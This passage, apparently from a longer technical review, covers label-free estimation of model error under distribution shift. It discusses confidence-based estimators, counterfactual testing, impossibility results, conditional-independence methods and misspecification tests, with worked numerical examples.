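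In both versions, the ErrX estimates correlated with the actual errors about as well as the scores from two methods designed for classification. Correlation is a weaker standard than accuracy, since an estimate that was always half the actual error would correlate with it perfectly. ErrX has the advantage of estimating the error directly, while an analyst must convert the other two methods' scores into error rates.

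One of the two is average confidence, where confidence is the probability that the network assigns to the class it predicts. ErrX is closely related, and without its refitting step it would be exactly one minus the average confidence. This is because ErrX draws artificial labels from the network's probabilities, so the predicted class matches the artificial label with a probability equal to the confidence. Refitting adds some error where the refitted network predicts a different class. If a network is overconfident on corrupted images, ErrX will therefore also tend to underestimate its error.

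### Average thresholded confidence

Analysts often correct overconfidence with temperature scaling, which divides the network's raw scores by a constant chosen on held-out data. But a correction that works on the training distribution often fails on another. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, proposed average thresholded confidence, which does not require the confidence values to be correct probabilities. It has three steps:

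1. Measure the network's error on labelled held-out cases from the training distribution. Suppose it gets 80 of 1,000 wrong.
2. Find the confidence threshold that has exactly 80 of these cases below it, say 0.7.
3. Report the share of target cases below the threshold as the target error. If 240 of 1,000 target cases are below 0.7, the estimate is 24%.

A variant replaces confidence with negative entropy, which depends on the probabilities of all classes, not just the most probable one. The table gives the average absolute error, in percentage points, of the variant and three alternatives, all after temperature scaling. One alternative uses importance weights based only on the network's confidence. Another estimates the error as the rate at which two separately trained networks disagree.

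| Shift | Importance weighting | Average confidence | Disagreement | Thresholded confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, corrupted images | 10.2 | 11.9 | 6.6 | 3.9 |
| ImageNet, natural shifts | 6.5 | 6.0 | 6.2 | 0.8 |
| Satellite images | 4.3 | 12.8 | 5.7 | 2.7 |
| Animals, same subgroups as in training | 11.1 | 10.5 | 9.9 | 4.2 |
| Animals, new subgroups | 27.0 | 26.1 | 23.5 | 11.4 |
| Objects, same subgroups as in training | 17.2 | 16.1 | 16.6 | 10.3 |
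| Objects, new subgroups | 31.5 | 29.9 | 29.6 | 18.3 |

Thresholded confidence improved greatly on earlier methods, but its estimates were still off by 11 and 18 points when the target contained new subgroups, such as dog breeds missing from the training images. Garg and colleagues acknowledge that the method must fail on some shifts.

To see when it fails, compare the estimate with the actual error. With s for the confidence and t for the threshold, the difference is

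$$P_Q(s<t)-P_Q(\text{wrong})=P_Q(\text{right},\,s<t)-P_Q(\text{wrong},\,s\ge t).$$

On the training distribution, the threshold is set so that as many correct predictions fall below it as wrong predictions fall above it. The estimate is accurate on the target distribution only if these two numbers are also equal there. The network can be misspecified, but its confidence must keep this relation to accuracy.

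Garg and colleagues analyze a simple classifier that uses a reliable cue and an unreliable one. Suppose the reliable cue's strength is spread evenly between 0.2 and 2. The classifier adds 1 to this strength if the unreliable cue points to the right class and subtracts 1 if it points to the wrong one. The classifier is right when the total is positive, and its confidence increases with the total's distance from zero. If the unreliable cue is wrong in 10% of training cases, the error is 4.4% and the threshold is 0.4 from zero.

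If the unreliable cue is wrong in half of the target cases, the actual and estimated errors both rise to 22%. But if the reliable cue also weakens, to a strength between 0.2 and 1.2, the actual error is 40% and the estimate is 30%. The estimate is too low because fewer correct predictions fall just below the threshold and more wrong predictions fall above it.

### Where label-free estimates fail now

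More recent studies find no method that works best everywhere. *Confidence-based Estimators for Predictive Performance in Model Monitoring* (Kivimäki, Nurminen and colleagues, 2025) compares estimators on synthetic data under covariate shift. Plain average confidence beat more complex methods in many cases, but the ranking depended heavily on the case. *Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels* (Kivimäki, 2025) tests PAPE, a method for tabular data that uses calibrated confidence. Across more than 900 combinations of census data sets and models, PAPE gave the best estimates on all three performance measures, though it has no guarantee under conditional shift or without overlap.

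Class imbalance also causes error. Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026) point out in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* that networks tend to be overconfident when they predict a common class and underconfident when they predict a rare one. A single correction for all classes can make overall confidence match overall accuracy while the confidence for each class remains wrong. If the mix of classes then changes, the two errors no longer cancel. Their method, MOVAL, corrects each class separately and combines several confidence scores. In tests on six tasks and 6,572 settings, it reduced the estimation error by 43% for real-world classification and by more than half for segmentation, where the model labels every pixel.

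The class mix also matters for radar. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) tests a method that compares a detector's outputs with the class proportions in the training data. Most of the method's errors stayed below 0.1, and it was less sensitive than average confidence to changes in the detector's predicted labels. It seems to work only when the true class proportions stay close to those in training.

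*Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) notes that many of these methods take all their evidence from the model under evaluation, so a shift that biases the model's predictions also biases the evidence. It proposes adding a second, more general model. *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, a study of chest X-ray monitoring, notes that a shift can change either this kind of signal or the errors without changing the other.

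Most of these tests compare estimated accuracy with actual accuracy. A misspecified model and a changed relationship between inputs and labels can produce the same gap, so few of the tests can distinguish between these two causes of failure.

### Data faults mixed with population change

*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) does separate two causes of shift, because the experiment introduced one of them. The model predicts which subscribers of a music service will leave. Recorded activity can fall because people listen less, which makes them more likely to leave. It can also fall because the software fails to match users with their listening records and fills the gaps with zeros. These users are as active as before, so their risk of leaving has not changed.

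The table shows the average error in estimating the model's F1 score, a measure of classification performance between 0 and 1. The first column gives the error from assuming that performance has not changed. Optimal transport, in the last column, pairs each new case with a similar labelled case and uses that label for the new case.

| What changed | No change assumed | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
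|---|---|---|---|
| Users became less active | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Half of the records failed to match | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Importance weighting is very accurate when the population changes. When the records fail, it gives extra weight to training users with no activity, who really were likely to leave. The fault creates a conditional shift in the recorded data, even though the relationship between true activity and leaving has not changed. Optimal transport makes the opposite mistake by assuming that labels stay the same when the inputs move. When both changes occur, each method is less accurate than assuming no change.

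Counterfactual model testing reproduces both changes on labelled data from an earlier period. The analyst uses the software's logs to find which operations failed and how often, then damages the labelled data in the same way, for example by deleting the same share of ages and filling the gaps with the same default. Next, the analyst weights the cases to match the new population, using only inputs the fault did not affect, and scores the model on the result. The score comes from real outcomes, so it doesn't depend on the model being well specified.

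Leest and colleagues tested the method on real data sets with simulated faults. When data were missing, its average error for the F1 score was 0.068 on the subscriber data, compared with 0.099 for importance weighting and 0.157 for optimal transport. Across the 12 data sets of the TableShift benchmark, the corresponding errors were 0.026, 0.040 and 0.122. On loan defaults with missing data, however, assuming no change gave a slightly smaller F1 error (0.029) than the method did (0.034).

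In these tests the method received correct information about every fault. Its accuracy fell when some of several simultaneous faults went unidentified. It also cannot reproduce a population change that the unaffected inputs do not reflect. In a 12-week illustration with the subscriber data, it missed a sharp drop in performance in week 8, when the rate at which subscribers left nearly doubled. The simulated faults had not caused the drop, and Leest and colleagues could not establish what had.

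The same method can estimate how much fixing a data problem would improve performance. In week 6, many user profiles failed to load, but fixing this would have helped little. A wrong payment code affected performance more. The size of a change in the data therefore poorly predicts its effect on the error.

### What language models' confidence reveals

*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) compares the stated confidence of eight language models with their accuracy on MMMU-Pro, a set of questions that combine text and images. All eight were overconfident on average. The gap was 10.1 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 5 and reached 59.6 points for another model. Still, more confident answers were generally more likely to be right. The study therefore uses confidence only to sort the answers into groups, and estimates accuracy by checking a sample from each group.

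Unlabelled predictions can be more useful for comparing tasks than for estimating an error rate, since a ranking can be correct even if every estimated error is too low. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) tested models without labelled examples on 316 prediction tasks from 31 tabular data sets. The distribution of a model's predictions was a strong signal of how well it would do on a task. Rammouz, Gonzalez and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Reliably Rank Model Performance across Domains without Labeled Data?*, used language models to predict where text classifiers would make mistakes in 15 domains. The resulting rankings were more reliable when the domains differed more in accuracy and when the predicted mistakes matched the classifier's real ones.

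### Variables missing from a model's representation of text

A language model converts text into a list of numbers, its representation, and some information may be lost on the way. Other relevant information, such as who wrote the text, may never have been in it. Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2026), in *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift*, study how such omissions affect error estimates. They use the doubly robust estimator described earlier, with a loss model and importance weights that depend only on the representation. Even with unlimited data, both lack the omitted information. As before, the bias is the average product of what the two components miss, which gives the bound

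$$|\text{bias}|\le |\rho|\,C_Y\,C_D\,\sigma\,\nu.$$

The five factors are:

- **σ**, the typical size of the error when predicting the loss from the representation
- **ν**, the root mean square of the importance weights based on the representation
- **C_Y**, whose square is the share of σ² that the omitted information would explain
- **C_D**, whose square is the proportion by which the omitted information would increase ν²
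- **ρ**, the correlation between what the loss predictions miss and what the weights miss.

(The printed definition of ρ squares the correlation, but the bound follows from the correlation itself.)

The bias is zero if the omitted information does not affect the loss, because C_Y is then zero. It is also zero if the omitted information has the same distribution in both populations given the representation, because C_D is then zero. For example, with σ = 0.4, ν² = 1.2 and a correlation of 0.5, omitted information that would explain 10% of σ² and increase ν² by 20% causes a bias of at most 0.03, which is three percentage points for an error rate.

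The analyst can estimate σ and ν from the data, but has to assume values for the other three factors. The analyst can choose these values, for example, by removing known information from the representation and measuring the effect. Lin and colleagues then add the bound to the estimated loss to get a worst case.

Lin and colleagues first applied this to GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, on mathematics problems. The training distribution was MATH, a set of competition problems that the model had probably seen before. The targets were two sets of altered problems, one with superficial changes and one with changes to the underlying logic. The doubly robust estimate was too optimistic for both, and more so for the second. They then increased the assumed strength of the omitted variables, the product ρC_YC_D, until the worst case matched the actual performance. For every representation they tried,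 the required strength was much greater when the logic had changed.

Most of the weaker representations gave a ν² close to 1 for these problems, as if the two sets of problems came from the same distribution. An analyst who checked the effective sample size, n/ν², would have found almost no loss of precision, but only because these representations did not capture the change in logic. GPT-4.1's own representation gave a much larger ν² and required the weakest omitted variables.

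Lin and colleagues tuned these strengths to match the actual performance, so the strengths reflect both missing information and any other error in the estimate, such as a curve that the loss model omits. Memorization could also be a problem. If GPT-4.1 had seen every original problem and none of the altered ones, then prior exposure would be an omitted variable with no overlap between the two sets, and no finite C_D would be large enough.

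A semi-synthetic experiment with Amazon reviews avoids this ambiguity. Lin and colleagues generated an outcome from ten word-based features, then hid a random selection of them from the model, so they knew exactly which variables were missing. They trained on reviews of musical instruments and tested on reviews of office products, 100 times. Models fitted to minimize the worst case increasingly outperformed those fitted with the ordinary doubly robust estimate as the omitted variables became stronger.

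In two further experiments, the true strength was unknown. The first used sentences rated for emotion, with training sentences that their writers had meant to be positive and target sentences meant to be negative. The best results came at an assumed strength of about 0.8. The second used hate speech data, with Reddit comments for training and Gab comments as the target, and the best value was about 0.06. Larger values eventually made the models worse in both cases. The difference between the two values is plausible because the first data set omits the writer's intention by design, while the Reddit comments came from communities chosen to resemble Gab's users. But an analyst without target outcomes could not have found either value, and assuming 0.8 for the hate speech data would have been far too pessimistic.

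## Why good performance cannot be expected in general, and when it can be demanded

An estimate of target error depends on assumptions that link the training outcomes to the missing target outcomes. A short proof shows that if these assumptions are too weak, every estimator fails in some of the situations they allow.

### Two worlds with the same data

In the first small case, the training inputs lie between 0 and 1, the target inputs lie between 1 and 2, and the fitted line is x − 1/6. Consider two possible true functions:

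- In world A, the average outcome is x² everywhere.
- In world B, it is x² up to x = 1 and simply x above that.

The noise has variance 1 in both worlds. The two functions agree wherever the analyst has outcomes, so both worlds produce the same training data and the same target inputs with the same probabilities. Any estimator therefore behaves identically in both. But the line's target error is 2.34 in world A and 1.03 in world B, and for any estimate T,

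$$|T-2.34|+|T-1.03|\ge 1.31.$$

T must be off by at least half of 1.31, or about 0.66, in at least one of the worlds. The safest choice is to report 1.68, which is off by about 0.66 in both worlds. With 100 training cases, ErrX gives about 1.15, which is close to the true error in world B but less than half of the true error in world A.

More training data would only show the curve between 0 and 1 more precisely. A more flexible model would not help either. It might fit x² perfectly between 0 and 1, but it would fit equally well in both worlds, and its predictions above 1 would depend on how it happens to extrapolate.

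The gap between the worlds has no upper limit, because above 1 the true function could rise or fall by any amount. For misclassification rates, the gap is at most 100 percentage points.

### The published impossibility results

*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) gives a classification version of the argument. Many points lie along a line, numbered in order. The odd-numbered points are the training inputs, all with label 0, and the even-numbered points are the target inputs. The target labels are all 0 in one world and all 1 in the other. Covariate shift holds in both worlds because the training and target populations share no point where their labels could conflict. The two input distributions also look nearly identical when compared by how many points fall in each interval.

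The theorems show that any classifier's error rates in the two worlds add up to 1, so its error is at least 50% in one of them. This limits error estimation just as severely as learning. A classifier that predicts 0 everywhere has an error of 0% in one world and 100% in the other, so any estimate of its error is off by at least 50 points in one of them. But a classifier that predicts 0 on half of the even points and 1 on the other half has an error of 50% in both worlds, so an analyst could know its error without knowing any of the labels.

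Suppose an analyst knows the training distribution and the target input distribution perfectly. Garg and colleagues prove that this knowledge, together with the assumptions about the shift, determines the target accuracy of every classifier if and only if it determines the distribution of the labels given the inputs in the target. In this sense, estimating accuracy is as hard as finding the best classifier, since anyone who knew the accuracy of every classifier could pick the best one.

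It follows that no method works for every kind of shift, even with perfect overlap. Suppose that half of the patients in the training data are ill, and that 80% of the ill patients and 10% of the healthy ones have a fever. A model predicts illness whenever there is a fever, which gives an error of 15%. In the target population, only 17% of patients have a fever. Two explanations fit these facts:

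- Under covariate shift, the risk of illness given fever or no fever is the same as before. About 30% of the target patients are ill, and the model's error rises to 17%.
- Under label shift, the proportion of classes changes, but each class looks the same as before. Then 10% of the target patients are ill, and the error falls to 11%.

An analyst who doesn't know which kind of shift occurred cannot even tell whether the model has become better or worse. Garg and colleagues make the same point with a mixture of two normal distributions. (They state that the two errors then differ for every classifier. This is slightly too strong, because the errors coincide for a classifier that cuts halfway between two classes that are equally common in training.)

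Factorizable joint shift allows both kinds of shift at once. It assumes that the importance weight of a case is the product of one factor that depends on its inputs and another that depends on its outcome. Both explanations of the fever data satisfy this assumption, so it rules out neither 11% nor 17%. Tasche (2026) notes in *Factorizable Joint Shift Revisited* that knowing only the target inputs is not enough to determine the shift under this assumption.

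The wrong assumption can also make a good correction harmful. Ben-David and colleagues show this with training inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1. In one version of their example, the label is 0 between 0.7 and 0.9 and 1 everywhere else. The model predicts 1 below a cutoff and 0 above it. The best cutoff is 0.7, which gives a training error of 10%, all of it from inputs above 0.9. All target inputs lie above 0.9, so weighted cross-validation estimates an error of 100%. This is correct if the labels there are still 1. If they have changed to 0, the true error is 0%, and the 10% estimate from ordinary cross-validation is much closer.

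The second possibility violates the covariate shift assumption. But Ben-David and colleagues show that the same dilemma arises under covariate shift if training and target points alternate above 0.9, as in their first construction.

*The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (Han, Qu and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result for prediction sets, which list every plausible label instead of choosing one. The set must contain the true label for a given share, say 90%, of the cases in every class.

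Suppose that the target inputs fall equally often into two regions, and that an analyst must list a certain disease as possible for at least 90% of the cases that have it. Half of the cases in the first region have the disease. In the second region, either nobody has it or half of the cases do. If nobody there has it, listing it for 90% of the cases in the first region is enough, which is 45% of all cases. If half of them have it, the analyst has to list it for 90% of all cases. Without target labels, the analyst can't tell which is true and so has to list it for 90% of all cases either way, which is twice as many as necessary if the second region is free of the disease.

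A prediction set that lists every label is never wrong, so safety is always possible, but adding labels makes the set less useful. Similarly, an interval from 0% to 100% always contains the true error but gives the analyst no information about it.

### Assumptions that restore an answer

An assumption helps if it excludes enough of the alternative worlds. Covariate shift with overlap excludes all but one, as does label shift under suitable conditions. In the fever example, each assumption gives an exact answer, but the two answers differ. Han and colleagues stress that their result doesn't rule out label-free guarantees under such assumptions.

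Weaker assumptions may give only a range for the target error. Suppose the analyst in the small case assumes that the slope of the true function changes by at most 2 per unit of x, the rate for x². This excludes world B, where the slope drops suddenly from 2 to 1. At a distance t above x = 1, the true function must then lie between 1 + 2t − t² and 1 + 2t + t², so the target error is between 1.12 and 2.34. The range is wide, but the analyst learns from it that the error could be more than twice the 1.006 from held-out training data.

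A correct parametric model is a much stronger assumption. If the truth is a straight line, its values between 0 and 1 determine it everywhere, and neither world A nor world B is possible. ErrX therefore does not need overlap, but Xu and Tibshirani acknowledge that it is "heavily dependent on obtaining a good parametric model". Without overlap, information about distant inputs has to come from the model, and a wrong model does not provide it.

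Labelled target cases can replace all of these assumptions. A modest random sample is often enough to estimate an ordinary error rate. If the true rate is 20%, 100 labelled cases give an estimate with a standard error of 4 percentage points. Guarantees for every class require more labelled cases. With ten classes, 90% coverage and 90% confidence, the procedure of Han and colleagues needs at least 51 labelled target cases from each class before it can exclude any labels. The number of labelled cases required for precise thresholds grows slightly faster than the number of classes.

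### Estimating error from conditional independence

Some researchers have tried to avoid assuming either a correct model or covariate shift by specifying the distribution only partially. Regression theorists often do this for the noise, assuming only that it averages zero at every input. Steinhardt and Liang (2016), in *Unsupervised Risk Estimation Using Only Conditional Independence Structure*, apply the idea to error estimation. They assume that each input splits into three parts, or views, that are independent of one another given the label.

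A simplified case with two classes shows how this can replace labels. Suppose that three classifiers each use a different view, and that each is equally accurate on both classes. Write $a_i$ for the accuracy of classifier i. If their mistakes are independent, the rate at which classifiers i and j agree minus the rate at which they disagree is

$$(2a_i-1)(2a_j-1).$$

Suppose classifiers 1 and 2 agree on 74% of the target cases, 1 and 3 on 66%, and 2 and 3 on 62%. The differences between the agreement and disagreement rates are then 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives (2a₁ − 1)² = 0.64, so classifier 1's accuracy, a₁, is 90%. The same calculation gives 80% for classifier 2 and 70% for classifier 3.

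The equation has another solution, in which the accuracies are 10%, 20% and 30%. Both solutions fit the same data, because swapping the names of the classes leaves every agreement rate unchanged. Steinhardt and Liang choose between them by reporting the lowest error among the possible ways of naming the classes, which is correct if the model is at least roughly aligned with the true labels.

The full method handles many classes and continuous losses. It replaces each accuracy with a matrix of average losses and solves for these matrices using the averages and products of the views' scores. The number of unlabelled cases it needs depends on the number of classes, but not on the number of inputs or model parameters. The guarantee holds even without overlap and when the model is misspecified, but it requires each view to carry information about the label. If the views carry none, no finite number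 of cases is enough.

Steinhardt and Liang tested the method on images built from MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. Each image combined three randomly chosen images of the same digit, taking every third pixel from each, which made the three views independent. They trained a model on 10,000 such images and then changed the brightness of the target images by varying amounts. The method estimated the error accurately throughout. But the images were built to satisfy the method's assumption, much as data simulated from a correct linear model satisfy the assumption behind ErrX, so the experiment does not show how often real data contain three independent views.

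A modest violation of the three-view assumption can roughly halve the estimated error. If classifiers 1 and 2 share some of their mistakes and agree on 80% of cases instead of 74%, the same calculation gives classifier 1 an accuracy of 95%, when its true accuracy is 90%. Such dependence is common. Steinhardt and Liang point out, for example, that people write the digit 4 in more than one way, which would make the views of an ordinary image dependent. They show that the method can allow for such subtypes under further conditions, but they call the assumption the most restrictive part of their framework and leave open whether the method could work with partly dependent views.

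One advantage of assuming independence rather than covariate shift is that unlabelled data can sometimes contradict the assumption. With four views, an analyst can calculate the same accuracy from different sets of three, and if the answers differ, the assumption is false.

Most of the label-free methods reviewed in the previous section use a network's confidence instead of independent views. Methods based on disagreement between networks are closer to the original idea, but they usually compare two networks trained on the same data, which are likely to make the same mistakes. In tests by Garg and colleagues, the disagreement estimate was off by an average of 24 percentage points on shifted digit images and 18 points on product reviews, compared with 3.5 and 1.6 points for thresholded confidence. The conditional independence approach is still useful as proof that an analyst can estimate a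 misspecified model's error without overlap if the data have a particular structure.

### How much overlap is enough

The two-world argument works only if some target inputs fall in a region with no training outcomes, or if the relationship between inputs and outcomes changes in an unknown way. Covariate shift with overlap rules out both. The proof that importance-weighted cross-validation is almost unbiased then holds for any model, so misspecification alone does not make the target error impossible to estimate.

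The next table gives the number of training cases needed for the weighted estimate to have a standard deviation of 10% of the true error. The first three rows use the quadratic example and the line x + 0.5, and the last row uses world A.

| Training inputs | Target inputs | True error | Training cases needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| N(0, 1) | N(0.5, 1) | 1.77 | 1,800 |
| N(0, 1) | N(1, 1) | 2.75 | 14,000 |
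| N(0, 1) | N(2, 1) | 9.50 | 820,000 |
| Even from 0 to 1 | Even from 1 to 2 | 2.34 | No number is enough |

In the first row, an estimator that stays wrong as the sample grows is at fault, because the training data contain enough information to find the correct value, 1.77. Cross-validation and ErrX both converge to 1.5. The weighted estimate can still be worse in small samples. With 100 cases, its standard deviation is 0.74, while ErrX is off by only about 0.24. The weighted estimate needs about 800 cases before its standard deviation falls below the bias of ErrX.

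In the third row, overlap holds and the training distribution determines the target error in principle, but a version of the two-world argument still applies to samples of ordinary size. If we change the true function only above x = 2.5, so that it coincides with the line there, the target error falls from 9.5 to 2.1. But 54% of training samples of size 100 contain no input above 2.5, and these samples are equally likely in both worlds. Any estimator must therefore be off by at least 3.7 in one of the worlds with a probability of at least 27%. With 1,000 training cases, only 0.2% of samples have no input above 2.5, so this particular obstacle nearly disappears, whereas in the fourth row it remains at any sample size.

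Xu and Tibshirani's logistic simulations are an extreme case of the third row. The normal distributions overlap everywhere, so the impossibility theorems don't strictly apply, but no realistic sample would be large enough.

The table also assumes that the analyst knows the weights, as does the proof by Sugiyama and colleagues. If the weights are unknown and can vary arbitrarily from one input to the next, populations that appear to overlap well may not overlap at all. Suppose that each input is one of a million codes. In the first scenario, both populations use all the codes equally often, so every weight is 1. In the second, the training population uses a random half of the codes and the target population uses the other half, so the populations don't overlap. With 100 cases from each population, the two samples have about a 1% chance of sharing a code in the first scenario and no chance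 in the second, so the analyst will usually see no shared codes in either.

Ben-David and Urner (2012), in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation and the Utility of Unlabeled Target Samples*, prove that this difficulty is general for learning under covariate shift. The total number of cases required grows without limit with the number of possible inputs, even under strong assumptions about how the two populations are related and with a small model family that contains a perfect classifier for the target. Most of these cases can be unlabelled target inputs, which are usually cheaper than labelled ones. Analysts avoid the problem by assuming that the weights vary smoothly or depend on only a few features.

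### Is a misspecified model a fair test?

Xu and Tibshirani held that we cannot reasonably expect good performance when the model is misspecified. Whether they were right depends on what we can learn from a test that uses a wrong model.

ErrX's failure in the logistic simulations was largely predictable, because ErrX cannot account for a curve that the fitted model leaves out. Beyond that, a simulation shows only how large the error is for the one curve the researcher chose.

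Treating that curve as a benchmark would also reward a method for suiting one example. Suppose someone modifies ErrX to fit a quadratic to the training data and draw the artificial outcomes from that instead of from the line. On the quadratic example with the target N(2, 1), the modified method converges to 9.5, which is exactly the true error. Now let the true function be x + 0.289(x³ − 3x). The fitted line is x, and its error on the training distribution is again 1.5. The best quadratic is the same line, because the omitted cubic is uncorrelated with x² under the training distribution. The modified method therefore converges to 1.5, while the true error is 24.8, more than 16 times as large.

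Some evidence from real images also suggests that tuning on one kind of shift partly carries over to another. Garg and colleagues took a method that estimates error from the drop in a network's average confidence, and corrected its estimates using labelled data from one kind of shift. On images of animal subgroups missing from the training data, the correction reduced the average gap between estimated and true error from 24.4 to 13.3 percentage points. Thresholded confidence did better, with an average gap of 10.2 points, and used no labelled data from shifted images.

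The main objection to exempting misspecified models, implied by Sugiyama and colleagues, is that analysts rarely have any other kind. Comparing methods only on correct models would also bias the comparison towards methods that need them. ErrX gains precision by assuming the model is correct, while weighted cross-validation gives up precision to avoid that assumption. Simulations that use only correct models would therefore show ErrX's gain in precision but not its errors when the assumption fails.

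A test does not have to be drastic, either. For the model y = x + cx² + ε, the next table shows how far the large-sample limit shared by cross-validation and ErrX falls below the true error as the omitted quadratic term grows.

| Coefficient c | Estimate | Too low for N(1, 1) by | Too low for N(2, 1) by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.02 | 5% | 24% |
| 0.2 | 1.08 | 16% | 54% |
| 0.5 | 1.50 | 45% | 84% |

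This is more informative than a single failure because it shows that a slight curve is harmless for the nearer target and serious for the farther one. With c = 0.1, a standard test on 100 training cases would usually fail to detect the curve, yet the estimate for N(2, 1) is a quarter too low. In their opening example, Xu and Tibshirani vary the shift gradually by increasing the spread of the target inputs, but they do not vary the misspecification in the same way.

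A defender of the exemption could reply that "mild" has no fixed meaning. The quadratic and cubic examples omit the same amount of structure on the training distribution, but their errors on N(2, 1) are 9.5 and 24.8. Graded tests with one family of curves are therefore a poor guide to performance on another. This is a good reason to use many kinds of curve and hide some of them from method developers, and a weaker reason to drop the tests. Where the importance weights have a known limit, the bound by Amortila and colleagues gives "mild" a precise meaning, since misspecification of at most ε at every input can add at most Cε² to the large-sample error.

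Xu and Tibshirani's remark is therefore right about the simulation it describes, where almost no training case resembled the target and no estimator could have recovered the missing curve without further assumptions. But it is too broad as a general rule. When overlap is good and the sample is large, there is a method that gives the right answer whatever the curve, so any remaining error is due to the choice of estimator.

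When overlap is poor, it is still reasonable to expect a method to indicate that it cannot give a reliable answer. The procedure of Han and colleagues does this by setting an infinite threshold for any class with too few labelled cases, which puts that class in every prediction set. ErrX has no equivalent, but an analyst can see from the inputs when no training case lies in the target range.

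## Checks that reveal misspecification before outcomes arrive

An analyst can use the target inputs to check whether training cases are scarce where the model will be used, but needs outcomes to judge whether the model is wrong there. Training outcomes give some evidence, and a few target outcomes give much more.

### Comparing weighted and unweighted fits

An analyst can test for misspecification by fitting the model with and without importance weights, because the best coefficients depend on the input distribution only when the model is misspecified. In the quadratic example with target N(2, 1), the slope settles near 3 with weights and near 1 without them.

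Kato and Kawarazaki, in *Model Specification Test with Unlabeled Data*, turn this into a formal test:

1. Estimate each training case's importance weight from the two sets of inputs. They fit the density ratio directly by least squares, which avoids estimating two densities and dividing them.
2. Fit the model to the training data twice, with equal weights to get coefficients $\hat\alpha$, and with importance weights to get $\hat\gamma$.
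3. Compute a Wald statistic, which measures the difference between the two sets of coefficients relative to its estimated variance:

$$W=(\hat\gamma-\hat\alpha)^\top\Big[\hat\sigma^2\big((Z^\top DZ)^{-1}+(Z^\top Z)^{-1}\big)\Big]^{-1}(\hat\gamma-\hat\alpha).$$

4. Reject the model if W is too large for a chi-squared variable with k degrees of freedom, where k is the number of coefficients.

Here Z is the matrix of model inputs and D is a diagonal matrix of the estimated weights.

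In 1978, long before the covariate shift literature, Jerry Hausman proposed testing a model by comparing two estimates that should agree if the model is correct. White (1980), in *Nonlinear Regression on Cross-Section Data*, gave a misspecification test for weighted nonlinear least squares. White's 1981 follow-up, which Wen, Yu and Greiner (2014) describe in *Robust Learning under Uncertain Test Distributions*, uses the fact that under a correct model any fixed set of weights leads to the same coefficients in large samples. An analyst can therefore test a model by inventing a covariate shift. But trying many weightings until the test rejects the model produces false alarms, so Kato and Kawarazaki use only the weights that come from the target.

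Their simulations, which drew up to 3,000 cases with four inputs and assigned about half to the training data, gave mixed results. When the true function contained a large squared term, the test rejected 19 of 65 fits of wrong models, including all five at the largest sample size. When it contained two products of inputs, the test rejected only 2 of 65, although the wrong models had roughly two to five times the error of the correct one. At some sample sizes, every test statistic was close to zero, even for the worst models. The estimated weights may have been nearly constant in those runs, since equal weights make the two fits identical.

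The test also seems badly calibrated. W should average 6 or 7 for the two correct models, but 25 of their 26 statistics were below 1.4. One reason is that the formula adds the variances of the two fits as if they came from separate data. Both fits use the same outcomes, so their errors partly cancel in the difference. The formula also leaves out the extra variance that uneven weights cause when the noise is the same everywhere. For a correct model with only an intercept, these two mistakes offset each other when the mean squared weight is 3. The test rejects too rarely below that value and too often above it. A bootstrap that resamples whole cases and repeats both fits is a safer way to estimate the variance, and Buja and colleagues recommend it for such comparisons.

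A large W does not imply a large error either. Kato and Kawarazaki also applied the test to data from a Tennessee class-size experiment, in which they created an artificial shift. For one model, W was 355 with one division of the data and 1.1 with another, but the squared error on the target was 0.109 with both.

### Which shifts the comparison can detect

The test depends on the shift, so it cannot detect misspecification if the two input distributions are the same. A very large shift is also a problem, because the weighted fit then relies on a few cases. The next table compares only the slopes in the quadratic example. It uses known weights and large-sample formulas, with standard errors that allow for the omitted curve.

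| Target inputs | Difference between best slopes | Standard error with 100 training cases | Training cases for an 80% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| N(0.5, 1) | 0.5 | 0.19 | 110 |
| N(1, 1) | 1 | 0.62 | 300 |
| N(2, 1) | 2 | 7.7 | 12,000 |

The most damaging shift is the hardest to detect by comparing weighted fits. An analyst who suspected a quadratic curve could add x² to the model and detect the curve with about 16 training cases. Comparing weighted fits is more useful when the analyst doesn't know what form the omitted structure takes.

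The comparison can also miss misspecification, even with unlimited data. Suppose the analyst in the quadratic example fits a line through the origin, and the target inputs follow N(0, 4), where 4 is the variance. By symmetry, the best slope is 1 for both populations, so the two fits agree. The omitted structure is now 0.5x², whose mean square is 0.25E[x⁴]. The error is therefore 1 + 0.75 = 1.75 on the training distribution and 1 + 12 = 13 on the target, more than seven times higher.

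Adding an intercept would expose this shift, because the best intercept rises from 0.5 to 2. It would not expose the earlier shift to inputs very close to −1 and 1, because the best line stays the same even though the error falls. Kato and Kawarazaki acknowledge that accepting the null hypothesis does not prove the model correct, but add that an accepted model can still be used for prediction on both populations. This is true in that the same line is best for both, but its error may differ greatly between them.

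Buja and colleagues suggest a graphical version that needs no target inputs. The analyst gives extra weight to cases near one value of an input, refits the model and records that input's coefficient, repeating this at several values across the input's range. In the quadratic example, bell-shaped weights with a standard deviation of 1 would make the slope rise from 0.36 at the lowest decile to 1.64 at the highest. The change in slope shows that the relationship is curved and which way it bends.

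When they applied the method to counts of homeless people in Los Angeles census tracts, the coefficient for the percentage of minority residents was negative where that percentage was low and positive where it was high. They plotted bootstrap refits alongside the observed coefficients to show how much of the variation could be due to chance. A flat plot doesn't prove that the model is correct, for the same reason that agreement between two fits doesn't.

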